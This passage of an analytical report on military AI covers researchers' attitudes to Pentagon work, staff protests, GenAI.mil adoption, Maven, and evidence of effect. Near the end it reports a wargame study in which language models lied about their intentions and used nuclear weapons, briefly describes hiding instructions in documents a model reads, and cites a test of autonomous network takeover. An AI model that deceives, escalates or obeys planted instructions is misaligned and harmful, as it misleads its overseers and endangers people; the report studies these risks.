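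A smaller majority chose access to unique resources, and some respondents mentioned military drones, unusual datasets and computing power. Computing power is probably less attractive now than in 2020, because the leading laboratories have far more of it than the Pentagon's scattered clusters offer. Restricted data has kept its appeal, since no company can legally collect its own archive of intercepted military communications.

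Money can attract or deter researchers, depending on where they work. A defence grant may fund a professor's whole laboratory, and one respondent to the CSET survey valued Pentagon money for research without an immediate commercial use. An engineer at a frontier company would usually take a large pay cut to work for the government. The survey is weak evidence of how many people would accept such a job, because it asked about Pentagon-funded projects, which respondents could often work on without leaving their employers.

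### Loyalty, rivals and the hope of influence

CSET's respondents mentioned doing good for the country more often than any other specific kind of good. ExecutiveGov reports that nearly 90 per cent of respondents in the RAND survey thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression. Silicon Valley's engineers therefore seem to accept the basic purpose of the armed forces, even though fewer than 2 per cent had served, compared with almost 20 per cent of engineers at defence contractors.

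Appeals to national loyalty leave out many AI workers. About a fifth of CSET's respondents who gave their citizenship were not American, and the United States normally grants security clearances only to citizens.

More than three-quarters of RAND's respondents considered China and Russia serious threats, but fear of a rival seems to motivate mainly people who are already willing to do military work. In the CSET survey, 40 per cent of those who felt positive about Pentagon work said a growing foreign threat would make them more willing to do it. Only 9 per cent of those who felt negative (three people out of 33) said the same.

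Just under half of CSET's respondents saw the chance to influence the Pentagon as a benefit. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, similarly argued in 2018 that bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract would let the company take part in the debate about responsible use. It is hard to test whether insiders make military AI safer, because an insider who stops a bad idea usually cannot talk about it.

### What puts researchers off

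Discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work was the most common drawback in the CSET survey. When answering in their own words, 59 per cent of respondents mentioned causing harm. Others disliked paperwork, security clearances, poorly resourced projects and limits on publishing. Few chose low prestige or colleagues' disapproval as drawbacks.

Respondents who felt negative about Pentagon work overwhelmingly worried about how the military would use their work, and only 6 per cent of them mentioned clearances or poor resources. Respondents who felt positive worried more about procedure. Cutting paperwork would therefore mainly help people who already want to work with the Pentagon.

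Secrecy is a particular problem for academics, whose careers depend on publishing. It may deter company researchers less than it did in 2020, because the leading laboratories now publish much less about how they train their models.

Distrust is harder to remove. Only a minority of CSET's respondents trusted the American military to develop AI in the public interest, whereas in a 2018 survey the American public trusted only university researchers more than the military. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, but two-thirds of CSET's respondents had never heard of them. After Aiken and colleagues offered respondents a link to the principles, over half said the principles made no difference to their willingness to do military work, though nearly all the others became more willing.

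Military use may not be what worries AI researchers most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 4,260 researchers in many countries. The most common kind of answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" was malicious use, at only 10.6 per cent. One respondent in that group listed armed forces alongside "bad actors" and "profit-hungry corporations". But someone whose main worry is misinformation may still refuse to work on weapons, so the survey cannot show how many researchers would turn down a military job.

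### How the answer changes with the use

In an experiment, Aiken and colleagues also divided 118 respondents into five groups, described a different Pentagon contract to each group and asked whether they would work on it. The table shows three of their results alongside those of the other surveys.

| Use described | Survey | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief | Aiken and colleagues | 86% willing (18 of 21) |
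| Predicting extreme weather for relief work with allies | Aiken and colleagues | 81% willing (21 of 26) |
| Augmented reality headsets for American soldiers in battle | Aiken and colleagues | 42% willing (8 of 19) |
| AI that uses lethal force without supervision | RAND, 2021 | 71% uncomfortable |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | Overwhelmingly opposed |

The groups in the experiment were very small, so the exact percentages are imprecise. But the gap between disaster relief and the battlefield was statistically significant, and RAND found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. A majority of CSET's respondents also said they would be more willing if the money were only for basic research. Such research may be less separate from military aims than they expect, because the Pentagon's calls for it often describe a military problem it hopes the work will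 help solve.

General-purpose AI makes it much harder for researchers to act on these preferences. An engineer can agree to build a weather program and refuse to build a headset for soldiers, but a researcher who trains a language model cannot make that choice, because the same model can help with a flood forecast or a list of targets. The only practical limits are the company's contracts and the safeguards it builds into the model. This helps explain why the staff protests of 2026 were about contract terms.

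### Do opinions predict where people apply?

CSET's survey asked respondents whether they would work on a hypothetical contract, so it measured stated willingness rather than behaviour. CSET nonetheless describes its own survey as measuring behaviour and RAND's as measuring attitudes.

Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, and compared opinions with real job applications. They based most of their results on the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated. About 30 per cent were concerned or strongly concerned about their work being used for military purposes, while 48 per cent had no concern. Respondents thought only 17 per cent of people in their field shared the concern. This belief might keep some objectors quiet, since they would expect little support.

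Concern about ethics had a limited effect on where students applied. Of the six considerations the survey listed for choosing a job, they ranked pay first and ethics last. Nearly two-thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Some learned from the survey that a company they had applied to was involved in something that concerned them, such as military work or invading people's privacy. Only 55 per cent of them said this made them less likely to apply there.

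Some of these students were probably being consistent. Most jobs at Amazon have nothing to do with the military, and several respondents said their answer would depend on the project. One student surveyed by Abdalla and colleagues would still apply to a company that sold cloud computing to the armed forces, but would weigh those sales before accepting an offer. Many students also feared they would not find any job. An experienced researcher with several offers can be more selective, so the survey is a poor guide to the choices of the people a frontier programme would most want.

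### Why most scientists stayed at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the best-known case of recruiting scientists to build a weapon, drew them mainly through fear of a rival. Many of the physicists who joined, especially refugees from Europe, believed that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. But when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory to become army officers, two leading physicists, Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, objected. Bacher took a post only on the understanding that he would resign if the laboratory came under military rule, and it remained a civilian institution.

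By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious prospect of building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left the project that December, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. The others kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested the first bomb ten weeks later.

Rotblat wrote in 1985 that his colleagues most often said they stayed out of scientific curiosity, to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared that leaving would damage their careers. He believed that most had no moral scruples about the work. He was recalling events from forty years earlier and disagreed with the people he described, but the motives are similar to those in the modern surveys.

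In July 1945, 70 scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking the president not to drop the atomic bomb on Japan unless he had first published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. By then the government no longer needed most of the signers to finish the weapon, so they had little power to insist.

Los Alamos suggests that people may stay on a project after their original reason for joining no longer applies. The comparison with today's laboratories is limited, because the United States was still at war with Japan and the scientists lived in an isolated, guarded town. A researcher in London or San Francisco can change employers far more easily.

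### Protests from 2018 to 2026

Google's staff discovered in 2018 that the company was working on Project Maven. Thousands signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. About 300 AI experts from outside the company signed a letter supporting the staff who protested, according to IDG's *AI-forskare protesterar mot Googles samarbete med Pentagon*. Google announced it would not renew the contract and would not support AI for weapons.

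Later protests achieved less:

| Date | Protest | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Thousands of Google staff against Project Maven | Let the contract end |
| 2018 | Some Microsoft staff against a Pentagon cloud contract | Kept its bid and won in 2019 |
| May 2024 | Nearly 200 DeepMind staff against military contracts | Took no decisive action in the following months |
| April 2026 | About 600 Google staff against classified military work | Made an agreement with the Pentagon anyway |

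The first two cases differed partly in how much money was at stake. Maven was a small contract for Google, while the cloud contract was worth up to $10 billion. The companies' leaders have also changed their attitudes, and Google has since dropped its promise not to make weapons or surveillance tools.

TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reports that about 5 per cent of DeepMind's workforce supported the 2024 letter, so DeepMind employed around 4,000 people at the time. The 600 signatories of the 2026 petition were well under 1 per cent of Google's staff, but if all of them worked at DeepMind, they would have equalled about 15 per cent of its 2024 workforce.

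In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to accept any lawful use of its models, two coalitions of technology workers asked their employers to refuse similar terms. The coalitions included employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). OpenAI and Google later signed agreements for classified work.

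Some staff then left, including Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, who resigned in March. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes her as saying that "AI has an important role in national security", but that surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". So she was objecting to how the company had agreed to military work, not to all such work. OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

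Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June. He wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. His case gives researchers less reason to hope that they can influence military work from the inside, at least if their managers do not keep them informed. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, also left that month. In his farewell letter, he criticised both the Pentagon deal and Google's retreat from its climate goals, according to *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026).

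Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Kirsch argued that current models are "not robust enough" for classified military use and that Google could do little to monitor them there, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Liguori's main reason was Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. Google says it reviews such contracts against its AI principles and staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

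The publicly known departures are too few to weaken a company of DeepMind's size by numbers alone. Forty departures would be 1 per cent of its 2024 workforce. Departures are also an incomplete measure of opposition. Kirsch said that employment contracts forbid staff from publicly criticising the company, and some current and former employees told the BBC they feared for their careers if they spoke out, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. In May, DeepMind workers called for union recognition and an individual right to refuse projects they found morally objectionable. That right would protect objectors who want to keep their jobs, but it would be hard to apply to people who train a general-purpose model for every customer.

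### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. The army wanted part-time advice on technology from them, and they could keep their civilian careers.

The appointments show that some of the industry's leaders were willing to associate publicly with the armed forces seven years after the Maven protest. They are weak evidence about researchers, because three of the four were serving executives, whose companies might benefit from a closer relationship with the Pentagon, and the posts involved a few weeks of advice a year rather than training models. The army avoided one of Groves's difficulties by offering military rank to volunteers rather than making it a condition of the work.

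### Zhu Song-Chun and the Beijing Institute for General AI

Zhu Song-Chun, a computer scientist born in China, spent 28 years in the United States. At the University of California, Los Angeles, he studied how computers can interpret images and reason about what people are doing, partly with money from DARPA and the Office of Naval Research. In 2020 he returned to China and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), a state-backed laboratory that works with Peking and Tsinghua universities.

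BIGAI explicitly aims at AGI. Zhu thinks intelligence should come from an agent that has its own goals and can learn many tasks from little data, rather than from ever larger language models. In 2024 the institute demonstrated Tong Tong, a simulated child in a virtual home that can tidy up or look for something to do without instructions. BIGAI itself compared Tong Tong's abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old, but tidying a simulated room is much easier than tidying a real one.

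Zhu told the *Guardian* in 2025 that China had offered him resources he could never have obtained in the United States. He wanted to pursue an unfashionable theory, and the Chinese state was willing to fund it. National loyalty and the American government's investigations of scientists with Chinese links at the time may also have influenced him, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much each mattered.

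Zhu's career also shows that funding a scientist's basic research gives the funder no claim on their later work. The Pentagon paid for some of his research, and in 2023 he urged the Chinese government to treat AGI with the same urgency as its early nuclear, missile and satellite programmes. His comparison of AGI to a military effort does not make BIGAI a military laboratory.

### The government as an employer

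Most US federal employees cannot earn more than about $197,000 a year in 2026. The leading laboratories often pay experienced researchers several times that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, about 500 years' pay at the federal limit. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that such offers were only for a few senior people. Those few might still be the people a new frontier programme would need most.

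Congress has let the Pentagon bypass normal hiring rules to appoint some outside experts quickly, for a fixed term and on higher pay than usual. DARPA uses such powers to hire programme managers, typically for three to five years, and many later return to universities or companies. In December 2025 the government announced the US Tech Force, which aims to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for two years on salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. These jobs may suit early-career engineers or people who can afford a short period of public service, but they are less suited to keeping together a team that trains one model after another.

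People also leave for reasons other than pay. The Defense Digital Service, a small group of technologists within the Pentagon's central AI office, lost almost all its staff in spring 2025. Politico reported that they were resigning under pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body then associated with Elon Musk. The staff had already accepted government salaries. Their resignations were part of wider departures from the AI office that year.

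The Pentagon has also had trouble counting its AI staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that the Pentagon had not formally defined its AI workforce or identified everyone in it. Without a definition, it could not reliably estimate how many more people it needed. The January 2026 strategy required every part of the department to submit a hiring plan, but the plans will not add up to a meaningful total if each office counts different jobs.

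Foreign analysts report that China's armed forces also find specialist technical posts difficult to fill, partly because technology companies pay more and place fewer restrictions on their staff. The PLA has recruited civilians nationally since 2018 for jobs that include research and engineering. The number of vacant AI posts is not public. The PLA can instead buy from the private companies that win many of its small AI contracts, so the work may still get done when a post is empty.

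Israel can compel people to serve in its military. The *Guardian* reported that the military unit that trained a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations drew on reservists who normally worked for large technology companies. Conscription gave the unit access to skills it might not have been able to afford. Conscription works best for short wartime projects, because keeping AI specialists in the military for years would damage the industry that trained them.

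### Buying the work without hiring the researcher

Most researchers who now contribute to military AI do so indirectly. They join a private laboratory, perhaps for the pay or the computing power, and help train a model that the laboratory later sells to a defence ministry and other customers.

A state that only wants to buy AI can avoid the shortage of talent almost entirely. The Pentagon does not have to match the laboratories' salaries, and it only has to persuade the few people who handle the installation to apply for a clearance. Researchers who resign in protest cannot take back a model they have already helped to train.

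Adapting a model requires more people who know the work is military, but a large company can probably find enough volunteers. In the CSET experiment, 64 per cent of respondents were willing to work on the contract they read about, and 36 per cent said they would express interest in doing so. Few considered resigning or protesting in public. Even if those figures are much too high for today's frontier laboratories, a company with thousands of employees may need only a few dozen volunteers.

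Developing a frontier model under state direction, by contrast, would need a large team to commit to a military goal for years, probably in secret. None of these surveys included a question about whether people would do that. The 42 per cent who would work on battlefield headsets show that such a team is conceivable, but they were answering a question about one project at their existing employer.

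The indirect route also makes the state depend on people who never agreed to military work. In the CSET survey, only 17 per cent of respondents said they always knew who was funding their projects. The researchers who left DeepMind said the new agreements went beyond what they had expected when they joined. Chinese researchers who train open-weight models may have even less say, because the PLA can download the models without asking the company.

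A state that relies on suppliers may also lack the experts to judge what they sell. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security specialists, quotes one respondent who complained of policymakers' "dependence on industry voices" with "no independent capacity for evaluation". That is one person's opinion, but it is plausible because the Pentagon struggles to keep technical staff.

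It is uncertain how much power this dependence gives researchers. They can refuse to train the next model, and the loss of a few people with rare skills could delay it. But they would have to act together, and if one company's staff resist, the Pentagon can turn to another of its suppliers, of which it had eight for its classified networks by May 2026. A researcher who wants to avoid military work altogether also has few places to go. OpenAI, Google and xAI have agreed to supply the Pentagon, and Anthropic objected to particular uses, not to military customers in general. Leaving may mean giving up the frontier research that attracted many researchers to the laboratories.

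## What military general-purpose AI has been shown to do

By autumn 2026, more than half of the Pentagon's staff had used a commercial language model at work. It is much harder to find out whether these models make an armed force more effective.

Evidence of access shows how many people can use a system, or have logged into it. Evidence of operational use shows that a military relied on the system in a real mission. Evidence of effect compares results with and without the system, for example by giving the same images to two similar teams of analysts, only one of which has the software.

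Officials often quote access figures as evidence of effect, partly because a website counts its users automatically and the total is rarely secret. Measuring an effect requires a record of how long the work took, and how good it was, before the software arrived. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that its GenAI.mil platform had passed a million unique users and was already speeding up operations and decisions. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* gives a figure only for the number of users. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a Pentagon claim that a 1,775 per cent rise in AI use was paying off. That is exactly the growth from 80,000 users to 1.5 million, so the percentage measures only access.

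### GenAI.mil

Reports of GenAI.mil's growth differ in what they count. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, calls the June figure "daily users". ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* gives it as the number of staff using the platform, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. Daily use by 43 per cent of the workforce would mean that GenAI.mil had become a routine tool within six months, but the figure may include everyone who had ever logged in, many of whom may have tried it once and given up.

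GenAI.mil had recorded almost 1.7 million users by July, according to Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives the most useful figure because it specifies a period. Two million is about 57 per cent of the workforce, though someone who asked a single question that week would still count as a user.

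According to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), the Pentagon announced in February that ChatGPT would join Google's Gemini on the platform, and OpenAI later planned to introduce it in July. On 1 September, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) still described the arrival of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as an expansion beyond Gemini. Staff had built more than 100,000 custom AI agents by July, but that total does not show how many were used more than once.

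Early users mostly gave the platform office work, such as memos, slides and award paperwork, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Some praised it for that, while others doubted it could do much more or worried about invented facts and leaks of sensitive information. One defence official dismissed it as "a collection of stovepiped commercial products".

The claimed savings are large:

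| Task | Time before | Time with AI | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report to Congress | 200 hours | 5 hours | Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the AI office |
| A cyber workflow in the 101st Airborne Division | 100 hours | 15 hours | Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force |
| An incident report for the World Cup task force | About 20 minutes | 90 seconds | Hetrick |

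The second and third claims come from MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Hetrick's team built both tools alongside the people who would use them, as the navy's software developers did in the 1980s. His figures describe particular tasks, but he was reporting his own team's successes, and the figures do not show how long staff spent checking the results. Michael was describing what the software could do for him, not the result of a trial. Writing a report to Congress in five hours saves time only if the report is as accurate as one written the old way.

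People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks given to 16 experienced developers. The developers thought the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had actually made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have since improved greatly, so they may no longer slow developers down. The developers' mistake is still a reason to be wary of time savings that users or managers estimate themselves.

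### Maven, Venezuela and Iran

The Maven Smart System is closer to combat. Its image searches are narrow AI, but its developer, Palantir, has added language models that can search and summarise the data Maven collects. In 2025 the agency then responsible for Maven reported over 20,000 active users, about 1 per cent of GenAI.mil's weekly user total in September 2026. In March 2026 Reuters reported that the deputy defence secretary had ordered Maven to become a programme with its own long-term funding.

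Maven is one of the few systems with published comparisons. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. A more favourable CSET study from the same year found that the corps, using Maven in exercises, could match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of roughly 2,000.

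Both findings could be right, because software that is worse than a soldier at recognising a tank can still save a great deal of work by searching thousands of images first. But the CSET comparison is between an exercise and a war, and two decades of improvements in networks and sensors probably account for some of the difference. Both results also mainly concern image recognition and data sharing, so they provide little evidence of what the language models added.

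American forces reportedly used language models in two operations in 2026, but much of what is known comes from people whom journalists did not name:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The forces that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in January used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir | Unnamed sources in the *Wall Street Journal* |
| Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used "advanced AI tools" to sort data in the Iran war | Confirmed by its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper |
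| Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles | Unnamed sources in the *Wall Street Journal* |
| Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested hundreds of targets in Iran and ranked them | Unnamed sources in the *Washington Post* |

The reports about Iran support one another, and the Pentagon's difficulty removing Claude makes them more believable. Cooper said the tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people always decided what to strike. He did not say which models his staff used.

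None of this evidence measures AI's effect. Central Command said it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and some commentators credited AI with the pace. But the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and target lists that planners had spent years preparing, and it does not measure accuracy. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed many children. The *New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry blamed outdated targeting data. That does not establish that AI played any part, but faster software would not have corrected the data and might have left less time for someone to notice the mistake.

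### GAO's ten projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, gives a more systematic view of what the Pentagon is building. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Argumenty i Fakty, a Russian newspaper, describes seven of these projects. The third column of the table is an inference from the newspaper's descriptions.

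| User | Purpose | Probable type of AI | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Detect and track enemy drones from the planned XM30 fighting vehicle | Narrow | Planned |
| Navy | Recognise targets from uncrewed vessels | Narrow | Being introduced |
| Special Operations Command | Let drones from different makers work together (a system called CHAOS) | Mostly narrow | In development |
| Cyber Command | Combine data through AI agents and a language model | General-purpose | In development |
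| Marine Corps | Help small units make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters | AI agents, probably general-purpose | In testing |
| Intelligence agencies | Find military objects in satellite images and video | Narrow | In use |
| Space Force | Distinguish disguised weapons from space debris | Narrow | Being introduced |

The one project clearly in regular use does the same kind of work Maven started with in 2017. The two that most resemble general-purpose AI were still in development or testing. The sample is too small to represent the department, and GAO warned against generalising from it. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials thought the true number was probably higher.

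The auditors examined how offices manage AI rather than how well it performs. They asked how far each project followed the Pentagon's six "Responsible AI" tenets, which date from 2021 and cover matters such as testing and governance. All ten offices had taken at least one step on governance. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Seven expected someone to monitor the system's output continuously once it was in service, and three did not know.

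Officials answered the survey between June and August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened and before Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some of the projects were at an early stage. An office still designing a system may reasonably not know who will monitor it, but the same answer would be more worrying for a system already choosing targets.

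More recent findings suggest that the Pentagon has limited capacity to check its AI. The division responsible for the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to help offices share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Another GAO review, published in April 2026, examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon. It identified six main difficulties, including early testing and continuous evaluation, according to Biometric Update.

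The January strategy directed the Pentagon to measure how new AI affects its missions. If offices do this and publish some of the results, outsiders will have much better evidence than user counts.

### Chinese demonstrations

China publishes even less about how its forces use language models in operations. Most of the public evidence comes from state media, companies and research papers:

| Demonstration | Who reported the result | Compared with |
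|---|---|---|
| A planning system built on DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds (2025) | Researchers at Xi'an Technological University | Human planners, who would supposedly need 48 hours |
| ChatBIT answered military questions (2024) | Its developers, some of them from the PLA | Other language models, by an unexplained measure |
| The P60, a military vehicle using DeepSeek, drove itself at 50 kilometres an hour (2025) | Norinco, the state company that makes it | Nothing |
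| One soldier supervised more than 200 drones (2026) | State television | Nothing |

The first result is the most striking and has a stated baseline, but it is hard to accept as a test of planning. A human team working through 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours would have about 17 seconds for each, too little time to read a description of the terrain, let alone make a plan. The human figure is therefore probably an estimate, not the result of a trial. The system spent less than five milliseconds on each scenario. A language model normally needs longer than that to produce a single word, so either many machines worked in parallel or a conventional simulation did most of the computation. The speed is not evidence that the assessments were correct.

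The vehicle and the drones may well work as shown, but driving and formation flying mostly need narrow AI, and neither demonstration included an enemy jamming signals or shooting back. PLA researchers' warnings about DeepSeek's risky tactics and erratic delays are more informative, because the researchers had less reason to publish them if they had not found a problem.

The American savings figures have some of the same weaknesses, because Hetrick and the Xi'an researchers were both describing their own work and neither offered an independent check. The main difference is that American forces have also used language models in a war, with some official confirmation.

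### Wargames and planning experiments

Controlled experiments can avoid these problems by giving models and people the same task. The most relevant ones tested planning, and others tested how models behave in an imaginary crisis.

In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said afterwards that the software's plans were not necessarily workable. In a later round of the same series, the software reportedly outperformed people on quality. The Air Force said that 97 per cent of the best system's plans were tactically valid, against 48 per cent for human operators, who took about 19 minutes. The 97 per cent figure comes from the best of several competing systems, so it overstates how well they did overall. The low human score may reflect artificial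 conditions, since the staff were experienced. The software may not have been a language model. These experiments compared software with people on both speed and quality, and most claims about military AI lack such a comparison.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested judgement rather than planning by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced an intended action and then chose its real one from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games. No model surrendered or made a full concession, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

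The models in Payne's study lied about their intentions and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed, which is good evidence that they can follow a complicated strategic situation. The study is weaker evidence of what they would do as advisers in a real crisis, because the models may have treated the scenario as a game to win and no human teams played it for comparison.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) put 214 national security specialists through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then gave the same crisis to language models simulating teams of players. Models and humans broadly agreed on strategy but differed on many individual actions, and the models were more aggressive under some instructions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices. That is a serious fault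 in a tool for predicting how a particular enemy will behave, although the models tested are now well out of date.

In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked seven models about 400 foreign policy scenarios. Some recommended escalation much more often than others. A headquarters that replaces one supplier's model with another's, as the Pentagon did in 2026, could therefore get different advice about the same crisis without any change in policy.

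### What the best civilian models can do

The clearest evidence of what frontier models can do in a military setting comes from civilian tests of cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over completely in 32 steps. The institute estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10.

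Unlike a user count, this test measures performance on a defined task, and the tester did not build the model. It also shows how quickly small improvements on each step add up over a long task. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30 per cent of the time would succeed at each step 96.3 per cent of the time, since 0.963³² ≈ 0.3. Finishing 60 per cent of the time would require 98.4 per cent on each step, and finishing 90 per cent of the time would require 99.7 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry one.

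Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. Even if both versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes more than a third of the time. The evidence is stronger that models could repeatedly complete a task no earlier model had completed.

The network was easier to attack than a well-defended one because it had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

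### From a test result to a usable weapon

The reliability an armed force needs depends on the mission. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, which may be enough for a spy agency that can try many networks over several months. A commander who needs to disable an air defence system just before aircraft arrive may get only one attempt, and a failed attempt could warn the enemy.

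Security is a separate problem, because a model can be attacked or leak secrets. An enemy could hide instructions in a document that the model will read, or plant false reports for it to summarise. A model can also infer secrets from harmless material. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, a technology company that sells security products, gave MeriTalk the example of a model that combines maintenance, supply and deployment records. The model could work out which units will be unready for war in two months, even though none of the records contains that information. A network that controls access only to the original records would not protect the answer.

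The model also has to fit the way a military makes decisions. Suppose a headquarters takes ten hours to get from spotting a target to striking it, and spends two of those hours drafting options. Even if software drafts the options instantly, the process still takes eight hours, because lawyers must review the plan, other units must clear the airspace and a commander must approve the strike. A force can shorten those stages too, but that leaves people less time to catch the model's errors. A user who accepts every suggestion is formally in control of the strike but is not checking it. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that troops need to know a system's limits and recognise when to make a decision themselves.

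## How quickly a small programme could become a large one

The Pentagon's present spending is a poor guide to what the United States could do in an emergency. It has announced no plan to train a frontier model, but American companies already have the chips, researchers and experience to do so. The government could direct their work by contract or legal order, buy shares in them, or take them over. Any of these would be much faster than starting a new laboratory.

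People in industry and government have discussed such steps. In March 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely as things stood, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Buntz (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* that Trump said in June his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake, and that officials had reportedly already held talks about buying shares. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Trump and Sanders talked about sharing the industry's wealth, not about weapons, but a government that owned half of a laboratory could influence what it trained.

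### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The commission defined AGI as a system at least as good as people at every kind of thinking, which is stricter than most definitions. The programme would have relied on private companies, giving them long-term government contracts and priority for supplies, but the commission proposed no budget. Congress has not created the programme. The closest it has come is the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI.

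Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted something similar that June in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He expected the government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, mainly because he thought start-ups could not protect such powerful systems from foreign spies. He thought the companies might remain private and work much as defence contractors do. The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic and the talk of public shareholdings partly fit his forecast, but the government has not merged the laboratories or taken charge of their training runs.

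### The Genesis Mission

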